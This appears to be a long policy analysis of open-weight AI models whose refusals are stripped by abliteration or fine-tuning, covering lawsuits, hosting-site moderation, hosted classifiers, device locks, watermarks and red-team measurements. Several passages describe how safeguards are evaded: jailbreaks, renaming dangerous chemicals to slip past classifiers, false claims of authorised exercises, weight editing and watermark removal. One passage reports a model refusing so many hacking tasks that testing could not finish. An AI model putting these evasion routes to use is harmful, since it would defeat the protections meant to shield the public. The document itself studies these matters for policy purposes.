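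The anti-hacking claim is the most straightforward, because the defendants allegedly used other people's credentials to enter computers they had no right to use. The section 1201 claims are more doubtful, because most district courts to consider the point don't count entering valid credentials as circumvention, and a stolen key is still valid. Microsoft could reply that the software also disguised its requests and redirected the results. Microsoft also alleged that getting past the content filters was circumvention, a theory the Register of Copyrights had found unpersuasive in October 2024.

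The court granted a temporary restraining order and a preliminary injunction, which allowed Microsoft to seize a website that Storm-2139 relied on. Members of the group blamed one another in emails to Microsoft's lawyers, and people on the group's channels published the lawyers' personal details. Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008* credits the seizure with cutting off the group's income. It records prison sentences in a separate phishing case, but no final judgment, damages or convictions in the Storm-2139 case.

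Microsoft had that early success because the group needed Microsoft's computers. Someone who strips the safeguards from a downloaded model uses no stolen credentials and enters nobody else's system, so the anti-hacking claim does not apply. The section 1201 claim faces the same objections as it would for any open weights.

### What Hugging Face removes

Most decisions about altered models therefore fall to the sites that host them. In *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, Gorwa and Veale (2023) call moderating models one of the trickiest problems in platform governance, because a model can both contain content and be an open-ended tool. Moderators have to guess what thousands of people will ask a model to do, whereas they can judge a photograph by looking at it.

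Hugging Face bans models based on their purpose, including those designed to generate malicious code. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy* reproduces a clause under which clear violations are "subject to immediate action". In early October 2026, the site took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, that its creator had marketed as "abliterated for offensive cyber". Abliteration is the popular method of editing out refusals.

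Stokel-Walker found that the same creator still had other altered models on the site in November. One was another version of GLM-5.3 that, according to the creator's tests, refused only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. A different uploader offered a version "built for offensive cybersecurity" and claimed that it had produced working ransomware in testing. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and not the others.

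If Hugging Face removes models based on their advertised purpose, an uploader can keep one online by giving it a harmless-sounding name. Hugging Face could test what a model does instead of reading its description, but a capable model without refusals will write malware whether or not its creator intended it to. A rule based on behaviour would remove nearly all such altered models, including those that people use for fiction or research.

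Hugging Face's emphasis on consent gives it a clearer standard for images of real people. *Announcing our new Community Policy* explains that the company considers consent both in what users see and in how people's identities are represented. Enforcement has been patchy. In July 2025 a reporter sent the company links to models for making deepfake pornography, and it removed only some of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* blames the site for enabling such images but does not oppose AI-generated erotica itself. Consent is little help in judging a text model that has lost its refusals, because no identifiable person's permission is missing.

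Hosts face limited legal pressure to do more. Section 230 of the US Communications Act generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what its users upload. It overrides inconsistent state laws but not federal criminal law, so a host might use it to challenge California's new duty. In the European Union, a host loses its protection under the Digital Services Act if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly, but removing a chatbot's refusals does not by itself make the chatbot illegal there.

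Some businesses sell altered models openly. Wright (2026), in *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model*, describes Abliteration, a Palo Alto start-up named after the method. At the end of August 2026, it launched a version of GLM-5.3 for "offensive cyber" and other work that most models decline. The company sets its own limits, and a spokesperson said its models won't write about child sexual abuse or self-harm, and they cannot make images or video.

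Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that US companies could sell access to dangerous capabilities without any regulation. Yet such companies are the easiest suppliers to regulate. They have addresses, and if they run the model for their customers, they can check who those customers are, keep records and close accounts. A law could require all of that. If the law shut the companies down instead, some customers would turn to free downloads that nobody supervises.

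### Fifteen percent of diesel pickups

The ban on defeat devices is a rare example of how restricting removal tools works in practice. EPA (2020), a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency, used evidence from about five years of civil investigations and found that more than 550,000 diesel pickups had lost their emission controls in a decade.

The altered trucks made up about 15 percent of the diesel trucks originally certified with the controls. EPA estimated that over their lifetimes they would emit more than 570,000 extra tons of nitrogen oxides, roughly a ton each, and 5,000 extra tons of soot and other particles. The effect on air quality was the same as adding more than 9 million legal trucks to the road, or about 16 for each altered truck.

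The true number is probably higher, because the agency counted only trucks in the cases it had investigated. Evan Belser, an enforcement official there, called the figure "the floor" in The Day's *550,000 pickups are cheating on diesel emissions*.

All this happened while selling the devices was illegal, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to ban AI removal tools. But the figures don't measure how many trucks would have lost their controls if the devices had been legal and on sale at every dealer. They also mostly cover the years before EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority.

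Criminal enforcement has since weakened. In January 2026 the Justice Department announced that it would stop bringing criminal charges under the Clean Air Act for tampering with vehicles' onboard diagnostic systems, which detect faults in the emission controls. It can still bring civil cases, but a seller who once risked prison may now treat a fine as a business expense. The text of the Act had not changed, which shows how much a ban of this kind depends on the government's willingness to prosecute.

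Enforcement would be harder for AI. Defeat devices cost money, and investigators could count the altered trucks partly because sellers kept sales records. Someone who uploads a free model under a pseudonym has no such records. Partial enforcement would also achieve less than it does with trucks, because one surviving copy of an altered model can supply everyone who wants one.

### The free-speech objection

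Americans who publish software can argue that a ban on removal tools violates the First Amendment. The main precedent is *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, which the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in 2001. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, had used its website to post a program that decrypted DVDs. Film studios sued him under section 1201, and a trial judge ordered him not to post the program or knowingly link to it.

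The appeals court agreed with Corley that computer code is speech, since programmers can read it and learn from it, but it upheld the order. Code also does something when a computer runs it, and a person can use the program to decrypt a film without understanding its code. In the court's view, section 1201 was aimed at what the program did, regardless of any idea it expressed. Such a law is valid if it serves a substantial government interest and does not restrict much more speech than it needs to.

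A ban on software that strips refusals could pass that test if the government showed a substantial interest, such as preventing serious crime, and drafted the ban narrowly. Research about refusals would have much stronger protection. In 2024, the AI researcher Andrew Arditi and colleagues reported that a small part of a model's internal workings determines whether it refuses. A court would almost certainly strike down a law against publishing such findings, because the law would restrict scientific knowledge. The ban on tools would then be less effective, because a competent programmer can write a new tool from published research.

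Altered models raise a more difficult constitutional question than removal tools do. People can't read weights as they read code, which makes weights look less like speech. But a law against models that fail to refuse would single them out for the content they produce. Courts usually review content-based laws far more strictly than the law in *Corley*, and the government would have to prove a compelling interest that no less restrictive measure would serve. A general ban on "uncensored" chatbots would probably fail that test, but a ban on generators built for child abuse images has a good chance of surviving because the First Amendment does not protect images of real children being abused.

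### Security researchers and other lawful users

In July 2026, Hugging Face turned to a Chinese AI model while defending its systems against an AI agent, because the safeguards on American models got in the way, according to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. People who defend a network need to ask many of the same questions as attackers, and a cautious model refuses both groups. The episode is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders, but weaker evidence for sharing altered models with everyone, since a company of that size could prove its identity and obtain special access.

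Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre that the Department of Homeland Security supports, told Michigan Public that police may also use altered models to simulate possible attacks. Weidmann, whose tool strips refusals, claims that most demand for altered models comes from legitimate research, although nobody can check what people do with a model at home. 何 (2026) reports in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* that Woodward accepts the value of altered models for investigating security flaws. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the benefits do not outweigh the risks, partly because nobody can control a model after its release.

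A legislature could exempt researchers, as Congress did for security testing in section 1201. The British government took a similar approach in November 2025, when it proposed letting authorised AI developers and child-protection groups test whether models can produce abuse images. Authorisation suits established institutions much better than independent researchers and students, who have found many security flaws. Arditi, who told Stokel-Walker he felt "a bit torn", has called for research into ways to customise a model without removing all its safeguards. A security tester could then use a model that discusses malware but still refuses to help build a bomb.

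### Copies that move elsewhere

Civitai, a site for sharing image generators, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models designed to imitate real people, after payment companies pressured it. Researchers at the University of Zurich found that the site deleted at least 50,000 of them, but users had already organised to save them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* traced more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, where people had re-uploaded them under names like "Test model". These were add-ons for particular faces and had not necessarily lost any safeguard, but people can move an altered chatbot between sites just as easily.

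The malicious files that Malspark found moved in the same way. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, 2026, but on that day KIberblick found an exact copy of one file on Ollama, another site that distributes models, with 173 downloads. It recognised the copy by its hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Hosts could share lists of hashes and automatically block identical copies, but even a trivial change to a file produces a different hash. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* suggests a more robust method. It mapped which models people had derived from which others, and used the map to find more than 11,000 uncensored models from a small set of labelled examples.

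A ban still has some effect after users move the banned files. Someone who searches Hugging Face for a celebrity's name won't find the models that users renamed. They have to know about the archivists' separate website, which matches each deleted model to its new address. That may deter someone acting on a whim, though not a committed user. Weidmann is already working to keep his tool available in case the large hosts take down altered models.

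A ban would do most to stop people with little skill or patience, such as a teenager who wants a fake nude of a classmate. It would do little to stop an organised fraud ring, which can keep its own copies of the tools and altered models. It would also burden honest users, such as security firms with reputations to protect, more than the fraud ring, because honest users would obey it.

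## The case for keeping safeguards beyond the user's reach

When a hosting site deletes an altered model, thousands of downloaded copies can remain on people's laptops. Some people conclude that developers should stop releasing model weights, the files that others alter. If the weights stay on the company's servers, customers can still try to persuade the model to answer a request it has refused, but they can't edit the weights to remove its refusals or share an altered copy.

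The argument holds even if hosted safeguards are imperfect, because a provider that finds a weakness can fix it for every customer at once. The publisher of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people switch to it, and those who want the weakness will keep the old one.

### Filters, monitoring and bans

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has released detailed figures on its filters. Its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the company first wrote rules in ordinary language about what Claude may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons. Anthropic then used the rules to generate training examples for classifiers, programs that sort text into harmful and harmless.

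The newest version works in two stages. The first is a check that uses little compute and runs on every conversation, looking for signs of a harmful request in the calculations Claude already performs. If it flags something, a more powerful classifier examines the request and the answer together. Examining both helps because testers had persuaded Claude to replace the names of dangerous chemicals with innocent words, which made the answer look harmless by itself. A flag from the first check only triggers the second stage, so the first check can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

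In Anthropic's tests, 86 percent of jailbreaks worked on a model without filters. The first version of the filters cut this to 4.4 percent, but it added 23.7 percent to the computing required and made Claude refuse another 0.38 percent of harmless requests. The new version adds about 1 percent to the computing required and refused 0.05 percent of harmless requests during a month of real use. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak, meaning one method that works for many different forbidden requests. The filters mainly target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the results are weak evidence about fraud or harassment.

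Monitoring can catch people who get past the filters. Anthropic looks for suspicious activity, investigates it, bans the accounts involved and uses what it learned to improve the filters. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts. It received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans, about 11 percent of those appealed. The total includes bans for breaking other rules, such as using Claude from a country where it isn't available, so it isn't a count of dangerous people.

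Providers often ban users only after the damage is done. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals, apparently linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, who used Claude to break into companies. One of them used a stolen access key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Another break-in took hours from first access to the theft of large amounts of data. Anthropic eventually cut off these people's access, but nobody could have done that to someone running an altered model at home.

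Filters work best against people who ask plainly or copy a jailbreak they found online. Bans most hinder people who need a stable account for weeks. A skilled criminal can steal another access key, but each change of account takes time and gives investigators more evidence.

### What a developer cannot take back

A developer that hosts a model can still publish the weights later, but publishing them is irreversible. OpenAI could roll back its GPT-4o update because it hosted the model, but it can't recall the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have downloaded.

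This difference favours hosting even when nobody knows how dangerous a model is. A developer that wrongly withholds a harmless model deprives people of it only until the mistake is corrected, whereas the danger from a harmful model published by mistake lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy. That danger may grow as people find better ways to remove safeguards and connect the old weights to new tools.

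Hosting may only delay access to a given ability, since open-weight models are less than a year behind hosted ones. The delay is useful when defenders can use it, for example to fix software flaws before criminals have a model that can find them. It does little to prevent fake sexual images, because people already have open-weight image generators that can make them.

The developer also has to keep the weights secret. In 2023 Meta gave researchers copies of its first LLaMA model under restrictive terms, and someone posted the weights online about a week after Meta announced the model.

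### Locks inside a device

Glasses, speakers and phones are harder to protect than servers because the owner can take them apart. Makers rely on digital signatures to control which software a device runs. The maker signs its software with a secret key, and the device checks the signature with a matching public key, which can't be used to create new signatures.

With secure boot, a small permanent program in the chip checks the signature on the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on until the whole system has loaded. If an owner has changed even one character of the signed software, the check fails and the device won't start normally. The device also checks the signature on any update before installing it. Many devices record the latest version number so that nobody can go back to an older version with a known flaw.

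If the model runs on the device, the maker can encrypt the weights. A protected part of the chip, which ordinary programs can't read, holds the decryption key and releases it only after the start-up checks succeed. An owner can use the model but can't copy the encrypted file to a laptop and fine-tune it there.

Remote attestation lets a server check a device before doing any work for it:

1. The server sends the device a random number.
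2. The chip computes a hash of the software it has loaded.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a key that never leaves it.
4. The server compares the hash with those of approved versions and provides the service only if it finds a match.

The random number prevents an owner from recording a valid reply, altering the software and sending the old reply again. Some banking apps use a similar check to avoid running on phones with a modified operating system.

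These locks stop nearly all owners, including good programmers, but they can fail when someone finds a flaw in the lock. In 2018 hackers published a flaw in the permanent start-up program of the Nintendo Switch games console, and Nintendo couldn't repair the consoles it had already sold. In 2025 academic researchers extracted attestation keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Anyone with such a key can make altered software look approved.

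The consequences of breaking a software lock depend on what it protects. If an owner defeats the lock on the recording light of a pair of smart glasses, only that pair is affected until the owner shares the method. If somebody extracts a model's decrypted weights, they can upload them and give everyone an open-weight model that the maker never meant to publish. A maker worried about that should put only a small model on the device and keep the more capable one on its servers.

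### The light on Meta's glasses

Attestation can confirm that a device's software is unaltered, but not that its indicator light still works. The device also needs a way to detect physical damage, and Meta's glasses show how hard this is to do well.

Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the glasses have had a recording light since 2021. According to Meta (2026), the light has no off switch, and the company tested its brightness and blinking so that people could see it in daylight. The glasses also make a shutter sound, but only the wearer can hear it.

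Since the second generation of the glasses, covering the light has turned off the camera, but the paid modification that 404 Media described bypassed this safeguard. Meta responded with its July 2026 update. It also removes advertisements for such services and takes legal action against sellers.

Android Authority's *Meta fixes distressingly obvious smart glasses recording LED loophole* (2026) reports that another gap remained because the glasses checked the light only at the start of a recording. Meta began fixing this in August. Both repairs support the case for maker control, since Meta could improve glasses people had already bought. They also show that a physical safeguard can fail for a long time before the maker fixes it.

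Meta can't solve the problem by moving the safeguard to a server, because ordinary photos go directly from the glasses to the owner's phone. Meta could require every photo to go through its servers, but it would then receive pictures of all the bystanders the light is supposed to protect.

Even a working light may not warn people. Critics cited by Quiroz-Gutierrez doubt its value because some people don't know what the blinking means and others can't see it well in daylight, despite Meta's tests.

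### Why server-added watermarks last longer

Companies can label AI-generated content by hiding a watermark in it or by attaching a note to the file, though a screenshot doesn't copy the note. A watermark lasts longer when the company's server adds it, as with one common method for marking text.

A chatbot usually has several plausible choices for each next word. The server uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two halves, then slightly favours words from one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured words. In 200 words written by a person, about 100 should come from the favoured half, and the count will rarely exceed 120. A count of 140 has less than a one in ten million probability of happening by chance.

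When a hosted model's text is watermarked, the user receives only the marked text and never sees the key used to mark it. With a downloaded model, the user's own software picks each word, so the user can leave out the watermarking step. The published code for Stable Diffusion included a watermarking step for images, and users could remove it. A developer can try to train the watermark into the weights instead, but users can fine-tune the weights, which may remove the watermark.

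Users can also remove watermarks that a server adds. They can ask another model to rewrite the text, or edit an image heavily enough to destroy the pattern. If the company lets the public test for its watermark, an attacker can keep editing until the test no longer detects it. Watermarks therefore mostly identify content from people who didn't try to hide its origin. A missing watermark doesn't rule out AI generation, because people can use models that don't add one.

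### Checks outside the AI product

Some safeguards work whatever model a person uses, because they control something the person needs besides the model's answer. For example, someone trying to build a virus from its genetic code needs DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Many of these companies check who the customer is and compare each order with a database of dangerous pathogens and toxins. If an order matches, staff review it before the company makes the DNA. These checks apply whether the customer used Claude, an altered model or a textbook.

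DNA screening has gaps. Some companies don't screen orders, and laboratories can buy machines to make short strands themselves. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported that AI protein-design tools could rewrite known toxins so that screening software missed many of the altered versions. Suppliers had improved the software before the researchers published, but it still missed some of the designs.

The European Union applies a similar idea to explosives. Members of the public can't buy certain ingredients above set concentrations without a licence, and sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. A bomb recipe from an altered chatbot is less useful to someone who can't get the ingredients.

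Keeping safeguards beyond the user's reach requires a step that somebody else controls. A teenager making a fake nude of a classmate needs only a photograph and a computer, so the first outside check may come when the teenager posts the image. Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request, but the victim has to find them first.

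### What users give up

Locks that protect a safeguard can also obstruct repair. Law360's *Makers Of Meta Glasses Won't Provide Repair Parts, Suit Says* reports that a Denver repair shop has sued the makers of Ray-Ban Meta glasses. The shop alleges that they refused to supply parts, software and technical documents that Colorado law requires them to provide. A maker whose camera works only if its light is intact has a genuine safety reason to control who replaces the light, but also an excuse to keep repair work for itself.

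Hosted services reduce users' privacy because the company has to receive a request before filtering it. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta sued over smart glasses privacy claims*, Meta has stored the voice recordings its glasses make after the words "Hey Meta" in its cloud by default since April 2025. Owners can't opt out, and Meta may keep the recordings for up to a year. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that contractors may also review photos and videos that people share with Meta AI. Meta says it filters this material to protect privacy, but a lawsuit alleges that workers in Kenya saw people changing clothes and using the bathroom.

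A hospital that can't send patient notes to an outside company may be unable to use a hosted model, as may anyone who works without a reliable internet connection. Both could use a downloaded model instead. The hospital could add its own filters and monitoring to protect patients from staff mistakes, but it could also switch those safeguards off.

Makers can use their control for purposes unrelated to safety. In *Meta’s AI ‘Perv Glasses’ Now Come With Stupid Comcast-esque Usage Restrictions*, Bode (2026) criticises Meta for limiting a feature that makes conversations easier to hear in noisy places. Owners get three hours a month unless they buy a $19.99 subscription. The Verge found that the feature worked offline, so the limit doesn't reflect server costs. If the glasses accept only software that Meta has signed, the limit is no easier for an owner to remove than the safeguard on the light.

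A company that can withdraw a bad model can also withdraw one that people like. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days because so many users complained. People who build their work around a downloaded model can keep using it after the developer withdraws it.

Independent researchers also lose access when a company keeps its model on its own servers. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's publication of its R1 model let outsiders do safety research on a model close to the state of the art. Researchers usually can't examine the weights of a hosted model, and the company can ban them, as Midjourney did to the researcher who reproduced film images. A provider could give approved researchers deeper access, but it would then decide who gets to scrutinize its model.

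### The reply from supporters of open weights

Many supporters of open weights share Weidmann's worry about leaving control to a few companies. In 2026, more than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights after Axios reported that US officials had considered restricting American companies' use of Chinese models.

In *Responsibility follows control*, Buytaert accepts that publication is effectively irreversible, and calls this the strongest argument for restricting it. But he would have a government block a release only if it had clear evidence for two things:

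1. The model would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other available tools already do.
2. Blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger, rather than send people to another country or website for the same thing.

Buytaert uses "catastrophic harm" to mean mass casualties or something comparable, which excludes fraud and ordinary abuse. As of July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model had reached that level, though he thought one eventually would. He also worries that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect them from competition without making anyone safer.

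Comparing a new model with existing tools is sensible for a single release but risky over many. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, none makes catastrophe "much easier", yet the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. A government could avoid this by comparing every model with what was available on a fixed date, but that might block an American model no more dangerous than a Chinese one people can already download.

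The demand for clear evidence is harder to defend, because a developer may learn how dangerous its model is only after the public has used it for months, when it can no longer withdraw the weights. Supporters of hosting would therefore require developers to prove a model is safe before publishing its weights. Buytaert could reply that no developer can prove a general-purpose model harmless, so this rule would end most open releases.

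The disagreement is narrower than it sometimes seems. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denied wanting a ban on open weights and called models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He supports mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed.

### Publishing in stages

A middle position is to host a model first and publish its weights only after testing what an altered copy could do. The developer removes the refusals from a copy, trains it further on dangerous tasks and compares how much it helps with how much models people can already download do. If the difference is small, the developer offers the model as a hosted service and watches how people use it before deciding whether to publish the weights. Casper and colleagues recommend research into this kind of partial access because it lets developers change their safeguards or their plans.

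OpenAI tested a harmfully fine-tuned copy of gpt-oss-120b before publishing the model's weights. The altered copy was less capable than o3, then one of OpenAI's hosted models, and in biology it added little to what other open-weight models could do. These results gave OpenAI a reason for publishing that outsiders could examine, which a test of the original model with its refusals intact could not have provided.

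Hosting a model briefly before publishing its weights achieves much less. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI offered Kimi K3 as a hosted service from July 16, 2026. British and American government testers found that the hosted version completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a test cyberattack, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop ways to exploit software flaws. The tests didn't show how an altered copy would behave, and Moonshot published the weights on July 27, four days after these findings.

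A longer delay would give testers more time, but they can try only the removal methods they know. If someone finds a better method two years later, the developer can repeat the test but can't withdraw the model.

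## How often safeguards are removed and what harm has followed

There is good evidence that users can easily strip safeguards, but less about how many do and very little about how much harm it adds. People who want to restrict altered models, or to keep weights on company servers, assume that stripping is common and causes harm.

### Time, money and equipment

In May 2026 the Financial Times tested altered models with Alice, an AI security company. According to the newspaper's report, carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026), the reporters removed the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes, using a free tool and no specialist hardware. The altered model then answered questions about a deadly poison that the original had refused to discuss. An altered version of Google's Gemma 3 answered a question about spreading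 a toxic gas through a crowded room and wrote code to steal credit card details.

Google replied that the method is "a known technical challenge facing all open models". Weidmann, whose tool the reporters used, said he had removed the safeguards from a newer Google model, Gemma 4, within 90 minutes of its release.

Removing safeguards could be inexpensive even before such tools existed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that removed most of the safety training from a model with 70 billion weights for under $200. But that team had to know how to retrain a model, while the reporters only had to run a program.

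Removing safeguards from the largest models takes more work. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports that Anthropic used about 2,200 graphics-processor hours, costing roughly $4,400, to strip them from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Anthropic estimated that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The original model had refused over 90 percent of clearly harmful requests. The stripped copy refused 2 to 12 percent and did no worse on science questions. GLM-5.3 needs data-centre hardware to run, but people can rent that, and altered versions were online within days of the model's release.

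Alice had run a larger test in April, described in *Okay, Here is How to Build a Bomb* (Orr, 2026). The company removed the safeguards from six models and gave them 110 dangerous prompts on subjects from phishing to nerve agents. The altered copies answered 96 to 100 percent of them. One model went from refusing every prompt to answering every prompt, so strict safety training had not made its safeguards harder to remove.

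Alice sells AI security, so it benefits from alarming results. Sokhansanj, who had no outside funding, found a smaller effect in 20 altered models that people had already published. Those models complied with 74.1 percent of unsafe prompts on average, compared with 18.8 percent for five unaltered models. The prompts differed from Alice's, but the result suggests that some models advertised as uncensored still refuse fairly often. Both tests measured whether a model would answer. Neither established that the answers were correct, and a small model can give confident-sounding instructions for a chemical reaction that doesn't work.

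### How many altered models there are

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for text models whose names, tags or descriptions contained terms such as "uncensored". By September 9, 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories, the online folders that hold a model's files. The site had more than 2 million models at the time, so fewer than one in 200 matched. The number of altered models grew fastest in the second half of 2024, often soon after a large developer released a new model, and growth had slowed somewhat by the end of the study.

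The repositories belonged to 1,303 accounts, but five of those accounts had 60.6 percent of the recorded downloads, and twenty had 85.8 percent. Most seem to belong to individuals or small teams. This concentration strengthens the case for acting against suppliers, because a hosting site could greatly reduce circulation by dealing with a couple of dozen uploaders. However, others could still republish the files, as Civitai's users did after its ban.

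The number of repositories is a rough measure of the number of altered models. Uploaders often convert one model into several compressed formats and may give each its own repository. The search terms included "roleplay", which could match a model made for interactive fiction that never had its refusals removed. The search would also have missed altered models with harmless names and descriptions.

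NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre where Samuel Hunter works, more recently counted over 6,000 models altered by abliteration. Michigan Public gives the comparable figure for 2024 as about 600. NCITE's total is lower than Sokhansanj's because it covers only one method of alteration, while Sokhansanj's search terms covered many. Abliterated models now outnumber those altered in other ways, which fits the spread of tools that need no expertise.

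### Why downloads are not users

Sokhansanj recorded 43.1 million downloads, with no figures for 837 of the repositories. By comparison, a single unaltered model from Alibaba had 38.4 million. Weidmann told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with his tool and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. Both Weidmann and ThreatDown, which gave a larger count, have an interest in high figures, since he wants to show that there is demand and the company sells protection.

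Even an accurate download total would not measure how many people use altered models, because Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person. A programmer who downloads a model to a fresh rented computer every working day adds about 250 downloads a year, while a company that downloads it once and offers it to 10,000 customers adds one. The total also includes people who try a model for an evening and delete it, and leaves out people who get copies from friends.

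In Sokhansanj's data, the most common altered model had about 8 billion weights, small enough to run on a good home graphics card. The altered models that circulate most widely are therefore much weaker than GLM-5.3. Harms that require only fluent text, such as scam emails, could come from millions of home computers. Sophisticated hacking depends more on the smaller number of people who can rent or buy powerful hardware.

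Counts are firmer for devices, because a maker that still controls a device's software can detect tampering. Meta has shut off the cameras on thousands of pairs of altered glasses, but nobody knows how many strangers their owners had filmed or how many other owners altered their glasses without Meta noticing.

### Marginal risk

Researchers use the term marginal risk for the danger that removing safeguards adds to what people could already do with search engines, unaltered models and hosted services. For example, suppose a criminal gets 1,000 scam emails from an altered chatbot. If the unaltered chatbot would have written 900 of them after the criminal reworded the requests, removing its refusals added at most 100.

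The harm a person adds by stripping a model's safeguards depends on how the altered copy differs from the original, while the harm a developer adds by publishing the weights depends on how that copy differs from everything people could use before. If the original would have answered anyway, the person who stripped it added little, and the stronger complaint is against the developer.

Some open-weight models rarely refuse harmful requests even with their safeguards intact. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports on tests of GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. The model refused none of the hacking tasks, and none of the biology tasks that could serve either research or a weapon. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so many hacking tasks that SaferAI couldn't finish the test. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from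 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), was less critical of GLM-5.2, calling its performance on safeguards and security "mixed". If SaferAI's results are typical, removing GLM-5.2's safeguards would change almost nothing in those two fields.

### The counter-terrorism benchmark

In a pilot published in July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism tested how much help 27 AI models would give a terrorist. The pilot covered 26 of the 152 ways the organisation had listed to misuse AI for terrorism. Four of the models were closed and 23 were open-weight, including two whose safeguards had been deliberately removed.

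The testers worded each request in three ways, with the user admitting they wanted to cause harm, giving no purpose, or claiming to be a researcher. Each model got one chance to answer, with no jailbreaks or follow-up questions.

The testers graded nearly 2,500 responses, recording whether the model refused and comparing what it provided with what a competent person could find through web searches in a similar time. An answer counted as meaningful help only if it went beyond the search results, and almost a third of the responses did. The models refused outright 57 percent of the time, and another 15 percent of the time they warned that the request was dangerous but answered it.

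Most of these models still had their safeguards, so the result is mainly evidence about ordinary products. It makes the added risk of stripping a model look smaller, because a would-be attacker can already get a good deal of help from an unaltered one. Claiming to be a researcher raised compliance from 17 to 42 percent. The two stripped models complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests, so removing safeguards still made a large difference, though two models are too few to show how large the difference usually is.

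Tech Against Terrorism regards its figures as a minimum because a real user could keep asking. That is fair for a persistent user, but some of the answers given to users who claimed to be researchers would have been acceptable if the claim were true. The benchmark also can't show whether anyone could use the answers to carry out an attack.

### Anthropic's tests of GLM-5.3

Hacking is easier to test realistically, because testers can let a model attack a computer set up for the purpose. Anthropic did this with GLM-5.3 and published the results on September 29, 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted in April because of its hacking ability.

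In one test, the models had to turn known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into complete, working attacks. Vonk reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could be due to chance. On 100 tasks involving other software, the scores were 4 and 6 percent. In a separate session, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

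Anthropic also tested whether GLM-5.3 would refuse to attack critical systems in a simulated world, trying each approach 50 times. The model refused a plain request. When the testers told it that the attack was an authorised exercise, it complied 64 percent of the time. A trick that requires control of the software running the model raised that to 92 percent, and the copy with edited weights complied every time. The false claim of authorisation didn't work on Claude, and the other two approaches weren't possible because Anthropic hosts Claude itself.

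For someone who already has GLM-5.3, editing the weights raised compliance from 64 to 100 percent in this test. Much of the danger existed before the edit, since a simple lie was usually enough to get the model to comply. Z.ai's decision to publish the weights of a model capable of this kind of work was the larger change. Fasano and colleagues concluded that the release significantly increases what malicious hackers can do, and that defenders can benefit too.

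Anthropic competes with Z.ai and doesn't publish its own weights, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. CAISI's evaluation offers a check on Anthropic's claims. According to Vonk, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far, but put it about four months behind the best American models. On the same browser test, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 61.1 percent and the best American model 100 percent. CAISI counted the best of three attempts and gave credit for partial success, whereas Anthropic counted only complete attacks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports more favorable figures from Z.ai, in which GLM-5.3 beats Anthropic's Fable 5 at finding known flaws.

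These results go out of date quickly. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that British and American government testers found in July that Kimi K3 never managed the most serious kind of attack on the browser test's 41 tasks, while the best proprietary models averaged 20 with their safeguards off. Dismissing the risk from open weights because of that result would have been correct for only about a month.

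### OpenAI's worst-case study

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with expert staff, good data and more than a million dollars' worth of computing, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. They found that the altered copy added little in biology to what other open-weight models could do.

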